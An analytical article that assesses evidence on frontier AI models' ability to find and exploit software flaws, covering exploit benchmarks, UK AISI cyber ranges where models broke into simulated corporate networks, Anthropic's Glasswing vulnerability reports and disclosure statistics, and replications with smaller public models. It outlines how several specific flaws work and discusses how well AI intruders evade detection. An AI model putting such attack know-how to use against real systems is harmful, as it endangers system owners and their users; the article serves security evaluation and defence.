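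### Turning flaws into exploits

Exploit tests isolate a narrower skill. The testers usually hand the model a flaw and measure how far it gets towards controlling the machine.

Anthropic tested whether its models could exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, in the engine that runs code from web pages. Mozilla had already fixed them in version 148. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control of the processor in 29 more attempts, Carlini and colleagues report. But the test ran without the browser's sandbox, so none of the 181 exploits could have taken over a computer through an ordinary browser by itself. The 181 successes also don't represent 181 different flaws, since a model that finds a dependable method can succeed with it many times.

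In one test, Anthropic gives a model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, without pointing it to a known flaw. The company grades the worst crash the model causes on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, tier 3 once, and nothing higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all ten on fully patched programs. One full takeover in about 700 runs would be a poor rate for a person but may be enough for an attacker running cheap copies of the model offline.

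Both of those tests are Anthropic's own. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported results on two new benchmarks led by university researchers. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine inside Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, and a program checks which of 16 intermediate abilities the model achieves on the way to full control of the engine's process. V8's internal sandbox stays on, but full control in this test is comparable to taking over one browser tab, not the whole computer. ExploitGym is broader, with 898 repaired flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. The model gets two hours and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to run code it shouldn't be able to run.

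| Test | Protections inside the software | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine, several hundred attempts | Browser sandbox absent | 2 exploits | 181 exploits |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | V8 sandbox on | 0 flaws exploited fully | 21 |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | Off in the basic test | 15 flaws exploited | 157 |

The ExploitBench result is the hardest to explain away. Anthropic ran its own models, but the benchmark's developers checked the transcripts, and the scoring program rearranged memory between checks so that an exploit could not pass by happening to use the right fixed address. Because the flaws were public, a model might have remembered somebody else's exploit, but in at least one case it took a new approach. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, had privately discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier public exploit, and the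 two had dismissed it as too complex.

In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them through a flaw other than the one the testers had assigned. The benchmark rightly excludes those 69 when measuring whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but all 226 matter for assessing the threat because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

Cheng and colleagues ran a third test on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. In a local simulation of 12 real thefts from 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit every contract, and it took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. With only 12 cases, one or two contracts holding a lot of money can determine the total, so the dollar figure is a weaker measure of skill than the number of contracts exploited.

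These benchmarks may already be too easy. Alex Goryachev reports on his own website that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and its predecessor scored 78.5%. These figures are secondhand and may not use the same measure as the 21 of 41 above. If they are right, ExploitBench could no longer distinguish between the best models within about four months of Anthropic's report.

### Adding defences

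A few testers have restored some defences to the test environment. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) built an isolated Windows network of several machines with endpoint protection, which looks for malicious activity on each computer. They tested five models from late 2025. In each scenario the agent started on a machine inside the network and had to reach a protected file elsewhere. In some runs the agent followed a plan written by an expert, and in others it drew up a task list first. In the fully autonomous runs it received only the goal and a description of its starting point.

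With the expert's plan, three of the five models completed all nine steps of the simpler scenario in 17 to 33 minutes. In the harder scenario, no model completed more than 6 of 10 steps. Without the plan, results varied widely. The best autonomous run, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 16 of the 20 tasks it had set itself, but the four it missed included getting into the target. In a different run, Opus 4.5 failed to obtain the administrator's credentials, which its plan required, but found another way to read the file. The number of completed tasks is therefore a poor measure of whether an attack achieved its goal.

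These are also the best of several runs, so a typical attempt went worse. Agents mistyped commands, mishandled credentials and repeated the same failing action with small changes. However, the longest reported run used only about 1.25 million tokens, a small fraction of AISI's allowance, and newer models have improved greatly. The protection was also not much of a test. In the simpler scenario, the expert's plan began by switching it off on a machine the agent already controlled, and no staff intervened when that happened.

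The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on a defended Windows network in 2026. Each model had an attacking machine and could issue one command at a time, without a scaffold. Half the score depended on finding flaws in compiled software and half on progress through the network, which Booz Allen checked against traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors. Mythos came first with 80, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. With an employee's stolen login, Mythos took administrator control every time, and three other models also took over the network. Without a login, only Mythos succeeded.

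Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet 5, which had come 15th with a score of 13, an inexpensive scaffold built for attacks, and the model did about as well as Mythos. The scaffold connected it to hacking tools, helped it recover from failures and turned single actions into a continuous operation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Mythos had no such scaffold and might have improved with one too. But no serious attacker would work without a scaffold, so a ranking of bare models is a bad guide to which are dangerous. A low score on any of these tests is also less reassuring, because somebody may get more out of the same model later.

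The flaw-finding half of the Booz Allen test is harder to interpret. Almost every model found a flaw that the testers had planted. In its report, the firm gives nine leading models a score of zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, yet it also credits Mythos with understanding that flaw well enough to exploit it. The Next Web could not reconcile the two statements. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since it published the ranking alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. It claimed that coordinated countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, but nobody has independently verified that figure. Verification would be useful because most of the other tests leave out the effect of an active defence on an AI intruder.

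In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success on simulated network attacks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion tasks. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. A comparison of two models is thin evidence, but it suggests that models can get better at breaking in without getting much better at avoiding notice.

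In a two-week project, AISI's engineers and security staff also used several models to search a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, a defended cloud system. AISI reports that the team found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown misconfiguration that let malicious users impersonate others. The exercise shows that models can find vulnerabilities in a defended system, but because the models were working with the defenders, it did not test whether an intruder could have exploited those vulnerabilities unnoticed.

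### Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that two OpenAI models solved in every completed run. AISI had spent five months building it, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, protected internal traffic and automated endpoint protection. The models started from a separate attacking machine without any login and had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password. Unlike The Last Ones, the range contains no deliberately planted route to the goal. The American security company SpecterOps helped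 build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The NCSC found no complete path to the goal, according to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and the older GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, excluding one run cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These samples are small too, but 12 successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate under the same conditions were much below 74%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

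AISI was struck that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this on its earlier ranges, where a model only had to recognise weaknesses planted for it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many qualifications to this result. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, as was a Windows protection for login secrets, which ran badly on the simulated machines. The systems also lacked the previous few months' patches. A router misconfiguration let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", although the models still had no passwords. The test is therefore good evidence about what these models can do once they have access to a network, but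 much weaker evidence about whether they can gain that access themselves.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not beat fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's results, because "hardened" has no standard definition and AISI's Zero Energy network lacked protections that another tester might require. AISI had announced in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team and no human or AI defender to respond to alerts.

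### From a range to a defended company

AISI concluded from The Last Ones only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once given access to the network. For such companies, a pass on the range is close to direct evidence of danger. It may even understate the danger, because a real attacker can spend more than the testers did or have a person steer the agent. Real networks also contain forgotten machines and employees whom an intruder can trick. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* points out that the network in Zero Energy may have been more secure than many live ones. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

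A company with monitoring and a capable response team can conclude only that it should no longer assume an automated intruder will lack the skill to move from one machine to the next. Zero Energy offers no evidence on whether the company's staff would stop the intruder in time, and Haigh warns against treating the result as proof that a model could evade a good security team.

The running times suggest how quickly a defending team would need to react. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours and the fastest more than five. If the attack set off a clear alert early on, a team that reacted within an hour would have had plenty of time to disconnect the affected machines, but one that checked its alerts the next morning might have been too late. Haigh similarly says that defenders could detect such attacks but would benefit only if they reacted in time.

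It's hard to say how soon that alert would come. AISI's earlier ranges did not penalize models for being noisy. A model told to stay hidden might work more slowly and fail more often, or it might hide well. Irregular's evasion scores of around 50% suggest that current models evade detection inconsistently, but the scores come from separate tasks, not whole intrusions. To find out, testers would have to run the same model on the same network with and without a response team, and count how often it finished before the team removed it. AISI has announced that it will isolate the Zero Energy network better and run separate tests that start outside and inside it. The separate tests should at least show how often a model can gain its own foothold.

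## Searches for unknown flaws in real software

A model that solves a published exercise may have read the solution during training. Carlini and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of old Linux flaws, because in a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs. A model that finds a genuine zero-day can't have memorised a report of it, so it must have worked out at least part of the answer itself. The flaw also wasn't planted for the model to find, as flaws on most cyber ranges are.

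Testers who search real software can count the flaws a model finds but not the ones it misses, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in, for example, an operating system. Benchmarks avoid this problem because they come with a list of the right answers. Someone else may also find the same flaw first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, blames Anthropic's long queue of unreported finds, which gives other people time to discover the same flaws.

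### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's agents each search a different file, inside a container with no internet connection. Before the search starts, the researchers ask the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' logins might get a 5. The agents start with the highest-rated files and work down the list.

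The last agent checks every report and also filters out valid bugs that would affect almost nobody. It runs on the same model as the other agents, so it probably makes some of the same mistakes. Human reviewers are still needed, though the agent saves them time.

The flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail are mostly memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm. When they sent Mozilla 112 bugs that the older Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, all 112 were real. They also reasoned that people had already removed the easy memory errors from heavily audited programs, so finding any that remained would be a hard test. Success with memory errors is weaker evidence that a model can find flaws that no tool can confirm.

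### The OpenBSD flaw and its price

Anthropic's best-known find is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's networking code. When one computer sends data to another, some pieces may go missing. Since 1998, OpenBSD has supported a feature that lets the receiver report which pieces arrived, while the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start. That mistake was normally harmless, but the model found a second one. If a single report both closed the only gap on the list and opened a new one, the system would try to attach the new gap to an entry it had just deleted, and crash.

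This could happen even though it seemed to require the start of the range to lie both before and after the gap. Computers store these positions as numbers that wrap around when they get too large, like a car's odometer, and OpenBSD never checked the starting value. An attacker could send a value extreme enough to make both comparisons come out true, and so crash an OpenBSD machine over the network as often as they liked.

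Outsiders can verify much of this account. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the repair, dated March 25, 2026, in OpenBSD's public list of corrections and traced it to code that was indeed 27 years old. OpenBSD labels the repair a "reliability fix". The flaw was the most critical one Anthropic found in OpenBSD, although it let an attacker stop a machine but not take it over.

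The search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the realistic price is the cost of the whole search. The search also produced several dozen lesser findings, which lowers the average cost per finding but doesn't help a buyer who needs a flaw as serious as this one.

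Even the $20,000 figure is only a rough guide to the cost of finding another such flaw. If the thousand runs were independent and only one found the flaw, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000. At $20 a run, the expected cost would then be between about $3,600 and $800,000. These figures cover only computing, not the work of the people who checked and reported the results.

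### Finds that gave an attacker little

Many services use FFmpeg to process video. Its decoder splits each picture into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. One number in the table also means "no slice yet". An ordinary video never has enough slices to reach that number, but a malicious one can. The decoder then treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes outside its memory.

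The underlying mistake in FFmpeg dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Tests can run a line many times without supplying the unusual input that makes it fail, whereas a model that reads the code can detect that two numbers might have the same value. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and turned up other flaws. But the 2010 flaw lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

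The third case involves a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart when they share a computer. This one is written in a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, but programmers can switch off that protection where they need direct access to the hardware. Mythos Preview found a mistake in one of those places that would let a malicious customer write to the host machine's memory. The mistake could easily be used to crash the host, but the model tried and failed to build an exploit that did more.

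Anthropic did not name the product because its maker had not yet released a fix. It may have been Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, AWS published *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), which described a very similar flaw, and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. That flaw was in an optional feature and affected no AWS service, and an attacker could have used it to run code on the host only if further conditions were met.

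These three cases are good evidence that the model can find flaws that people and tools had missed for years, but much weaker evidence that it can take over machines. There is better evidence of that from FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos Preview found a flaw in its file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that gave someone without a login full control of the machine.

### Checking thousands of reports

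Anthropic said at launch that it had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, and supported this by having contractors review 198 of the reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time, and were within one level 98% of the time. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if this held for the rest, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws.

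The main problem with the sample of 198 reports is how it was selected, rather than its size. Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so reports further down the queue could be quite different. If the selection had been random, the true rate of exact agreement would probably lie between about 84% and 93%. Agreement about severity also doesn't show that the maintainer would accept the report as a vulnerability.

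A larger review soon gave a less favorable result. The May 22 update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covered 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

Anthropic (2026) still showed 88% exact agreement on its public dashboard of November 2, this time for 1,868 findings. The two results probably differ because they cover different findings. The dashboard compares ratings only for findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and the company prioritizes serious ones, so many of the flaws that reviewers downgraded may never have entered the comparison.

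Agreement was also much weaker on the worst flaws than overall. Of the 302 findings that the model rated critical, the firms gave only 170, or 56%, the same rating. They lowered 110 to high and 22 further. They also raised 19 findings to critical, which left 189 critical flaws, 37% fewer than the model had counted. An estimate of a thousand critical flaws based on the model's ratings should therefore be reduced by a similar proportion.

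Maintainers were stricter about severity than the firms. Garrity compared findings that both the model and the maintainer had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic explains that projects often have their own severity rules, which the model does not have access to. That is a fair defence of the model's judgment, but also a good reason not to use its ratings to estimate how many dangerous flaws exist.

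### From discovery to repair

Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws at launch, so Anthropic could not safely publish the rest. Instead, it published hashes of reports, which are short strings calculated from each document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a report from its hash or produce a different document with the same hash. When Anthropic eventually publishes a report, anyone can calculate its hash and confirm that the company already had that report in April.

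Until then, readers cannot judge the quality of a find from its hash, and Carlini and colleagues admit that the hidden documents could even be empty. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy" about data in which almost nothing had been patched, and objected that the company was simply asking for trust. Under Anthropic's own 135-day limit, the last deadline for flaws reported by launch day was August 20.

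Anthropic has since released details of many flaws and kept a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a security mailing list, reproduces the first figures, so later counts can be compared with them. Anthropic also keeps a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck has counted the entries marked as fixed, most recently in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

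| 2026 | Potential flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched, by Anthropic's count | Marked fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May to June | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 27 |
| Early September | 26,153 | not given | 421 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

By Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. The patched share of everything the models had flagged rose only from 1.6% in September to 1.7% in November, because the number of flagged flaws grew about as fast as the number of patches. Many of these potential flaws may not be real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before any checking, and the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 by November.

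The ledger shows far fewer fixes than the dashboard, and the reason is unclear. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic identifies a flaw in the ledger only after its disclosure period ends. Garrity suspects that Anthropic compiled the ledger partly with AI and did not review it carefully enough. Even by the dashboard's count, only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch.

In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated one another. VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawn entries and 1,654 duplicates. Duplicates were more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries, even though Anthropic gave each agent a separate file partly to avoid them. Anthropic calls 94.2% of the reviewed findings valid, but this is less impressive because the figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

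Human work is the slow part of the process. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports. At launch, human reviewers validated every report before Anthropic sent it. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers preferred this. Skipping the check gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers to work out which ones are correct. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for its models, partly to help projects write patches.

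Anthropic has also tried to reduce the number of flaws that need individual attention. In a study of 25 open-source projects, it used Claude to look for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily and found almost 500 problems, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, responded with a version that put about 20% of its code out of reach of people who had not logged in. Such a change protects against undiscovered flaws in that code, so it could be more useful than many individual repairs.

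### Owners and maintainers on the results

Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. More effort or a larger budget could explain some of the increase. The comparison implies that Opus 4.6 found at most 27 vulnerabilities, although Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 real bugs from that model. If the two figures cover the same search, most of those bugs were not security flaws.

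Mozilla could fix flaws quickly because the product was its own. Anthropic saw the same advantage among business customers who used the public model Opus 4.7 to scan their own code and patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Volunteers who maintain open-source software in their spare time have far less capacity, so the low repair rate in Anthropic's open-source project is a poor guide to how quickly a large company can fix what a model finds.

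Other companies with access to Mythos Preview also viewed it positively. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, used it to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered its rate of false reports lower than that of human testers. By October, the partners' total for April to July had reached at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure came from a survey of a limited group of partners, and Anthropic thinks the full effect is at least five times larger. Outsiders have no records to check either figure against.

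Open-source maintainers had noticed a change in AI-written reports before the announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said the reports had suddenly gone from obviously wrong to good. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, described a "plain security report tsunami" that took up hours of his day. Willison quoted both men in support of Anthropic's caution. Their remarks were about AI reports in general, so they confirm that models had become useful but not that Mythos Preview was exceptional.

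Stenberg's experience with Anthropic's own reports was more mixed. Of the five findings from an early search of curl with Mythos Preview, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that projects can join to receive reports. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), curl's developers found that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

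Anthropic itself checked 97 serious findings from 48 projects, classed only one as a false positive and judged that 85 deserved formal disclosure, according to the-geek.ru's *Anthropic запустила бесплатный сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода*. Part of the difference from curl's results is probably a matter of definition. A crash can be real and still not count as a vulnerability if no attacker could cause it in normal use, and the project's maintainers are usually best placed to know that. Curl is also a single project that people have examined for years, so its results may be worse than average.

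Most of the flaws that Britain's AISI found in its own cloud platform came from the way the system was set up. The platform's code was private, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three methods: a model reads the source code, an agent probes the running system by itself, or a security researcher directs the model and approves each action.

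Reading the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most alarming reports, but it took the most human time. An engineer who knew the system found that many of the supposedly serious problems were harmless, deliberate or already handled elsewhere. The two methods that tested the live system both found a way for an ordinary researcher to reach other people's data in five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

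One model found this route for less than £150, and model fees for the whole project came to less than £1,000. As with OpenBSD, the project total is the better guide to the cost, although it excludes two weeks of staff time. The attacker in this exercise started with a researcher's access to the system, so the result is most relevant to a dishonest employee or an intruder who has already stolen a login.

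AISI had left its usual monitoring on. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected some of its more aggressive actions, including repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials.

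## Repeating the results with smaller and public models

Withholding a model protects people only if attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, the security companies AISLE and Vidoc Security reported that models anyone could use had recognised several of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Both companies sell AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, so they gain if customers decide they don't need Anthropic's model. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier cited AISLE's result as a replication of many of Anthropic's published examples, and saw no reason to think the model was unique. If he is right, releasing Mythos Preview would have added little danger, but only because attackers already had much of what it offered.

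### Eight small models and two well-known flaws

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small or open-weight models only the function containing the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had used to gain full control of a machine. He also told them that the function handles login data from the network and that the sender supplies one of the lengths. Each model answered in a single reply, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

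The FreeBSD flaw is fairly easy to see in the right function, because the code copies data into a fixed space without checking that it fits. The OpenBSD flaw is harder because it depends on position numbers wrapping around. Fort prompted the models to consider this, but only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and the other six did worse. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust. The successful models probably had not memorised the answers, since both fixes had been public for only about two weeks.

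A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort gave six models both versions, three times each. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12 of 18. GPT-OSS-120b cleared the repaired code every time, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 never did. Most of the models had correctly worked out how much space was left, so their original successes weren't empty guesses. But if a model flags both versions, its user can't tell from its answers which one is vulnerable.

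The false-alarm rate of 12 in 18 comes from runs on a single function that closely resembles a vulnerable one, and Fort thinks his prompt probably encouraged the models to find something. The rate should be lower on ordinary code.

### What false alarms cost in a large program

Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A detector that catches all ten but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions produces about 66,670 reports, and only one in 6,667 is right. If a person needs ten minutes to check each report, the whole pile takes more than five years of full-time work. Other invented detectors show how much the false-alarm rate matters:

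| Sound functions flagged | Flaws caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 10 | about 66,660 | 0.015% |
| 1% | 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 5 | about 10 | 33% |

Most maintainers would prefer the last detector, even though it misses half the flaws. GPT-OSS-120b was right about the repaired function three times out of three, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 71%, so the result doesn't show that it belongs in that row. Testers would need thousands of sound functions to measure a rate of 0.01%.

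### From a function to a file

A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort concedes that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He replies that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search to small pieces of code anyway, and that Anthropic's ranking of files did some of this narrowing for Mythos Preview. But ranking still leaves the agent a whole file to search, and the OpenBSD file has more than 4,400 lines.

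Vidoc's test came closer to those conditions. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how the company gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the right file in an open-source coding agent. The model first split the file into parts, 42 in the case of FreeBSD. A separate agent then examined each part and could look elsewhere in the code to check a suspicion.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, along with a flaw that let the encryption library Botan trust a forged certificate. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Both models only partly identified the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another encryption library. In the closest wolfSSL run, the model identified a missing check in the right place but got the check's purpose wrong. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

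Vidoc Security concludes that public models can already achieve much the same results as Mythos Preview. This somewhat overstates its evidence, which is three clear successes in five cases. Each case was run only three times, so a model that succeeded in every run could still have a true success rate as low as 29%. The company does not report how many false findings its agents produced, so readers cannot work out how much human checking the method would require on an unfamiliar program.

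Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, tested the objection. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compares five public models on a whole file and on the vulnerable function alone, with eight runs of each. Two of the models are Chinese, and Semgrep classes them as open-source. No model gave a fully correct account of either flaw from the whole file, and Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of those runs. Given only the function, it explained the flaw fully once and gave two of its three parts in the other seven runs. The FreeBSD function was easier, and all three flagship models recognised the general nature of its flaw every time.

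Given the right file, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs and in none of Semgrep's eight. The two companies graded answers differently, but the most obvious explanation for the gap is that Vidoc's agents split the file first. That supports Fort's point about scaffolds.

In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) of University College London tested three models on six flaws that they could link to Mythos Preview from public records. They gave each model the right file and three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the target in 5 of 18 attempts, including all three at the FreeBSD flaw. A model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, and Kimi K2 never did. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. However, the identifier the paper lists for the Opus model belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Kimi K2 was also a 2025 version, so only the GPT-5.5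 figure is a fair guide to what public models could do at the time.

The models usually failed because they settled too early on a different suspected flaw in the same file. Kimi K2 submitted 21 candidates, more than either other model, and none matched the target flaw. David and Gervais note that their test included no files without flaws, so it can't measure false alarms.

These failures don't show that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, because nobody ran it under the same conditions. Anthropic had needed about a thousand runs across OpenBSD. If a public model found the flaw in 1% of its attempts on the right file, it would miss the flaw in all eight attempts 92% of the time.

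### AISLE's scan of a whole kernel

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the objection with a new experiment. He wrote a simple scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws and then reviews its findings several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence, but it can't run anything. Using OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano, the scanner went through about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel in ten hours.

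Hundreds of findings remained after the reviews. Fort ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some by the time he wrote. One was a memory error about 26 years old whose severity was still uncertain. Model fees for this scan, a scan of the OpenBSD kernel, and all his comparison tests totaled less than $100, not counting the time people spent on review.

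The scan shows that a cheap model can find real, unknown bugs without anyone telling it where to look. It is weaker evidence that such a model would have found Anthropic's best examples. Fort's success rates for the known FreeBSD flaw come from runs on the one file that contains it, and he doesn't report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw.

The repeated reviews reduced false alarms, but the models also missed the FreeBSD flaw more often. Three models took both this test and the earlier one on the isolated function. In the earlier test, they caught the flaw in nine of nine runs and cleared the repaired code in five of nine. With the scanner, they caught it in six of nine and cleared the repaired code in eight of nine. The scanner runs were harder because they covered a whole file, and Fort counted a false alarm only if it concerned this particular flaw.

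An outside researcher, clearbluejar, got a much noisier result. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, produced 30 findings that passed review. clearbluejar read all 30 and found one real bug, which wasn't the famous flaw. Fort's scan produced far fewer such findings per file, although the files clearbluejar scanned handle network requests and may look more suspicious than most.

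The miss was bad luck, since Gemma identified the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the right file. The false alarms were more persistent, so clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model traced whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code. This cut the 30 findings to five, which still needed checking by hand. In a separate check, the new stage kept the famous flaw all five times.

AISLE also cites the record of its full commercial system. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that FreeBSD credited AISLE and Anthropic with three vulnerabilities each in the same release period, and that AISLE found its three after the maintainers had patched Anthropic's best-known one. AISLE found 20 of the 23 flaws disclosed over three OpenSSL releases. It was also credited with at least five vulnerabilities in curl.

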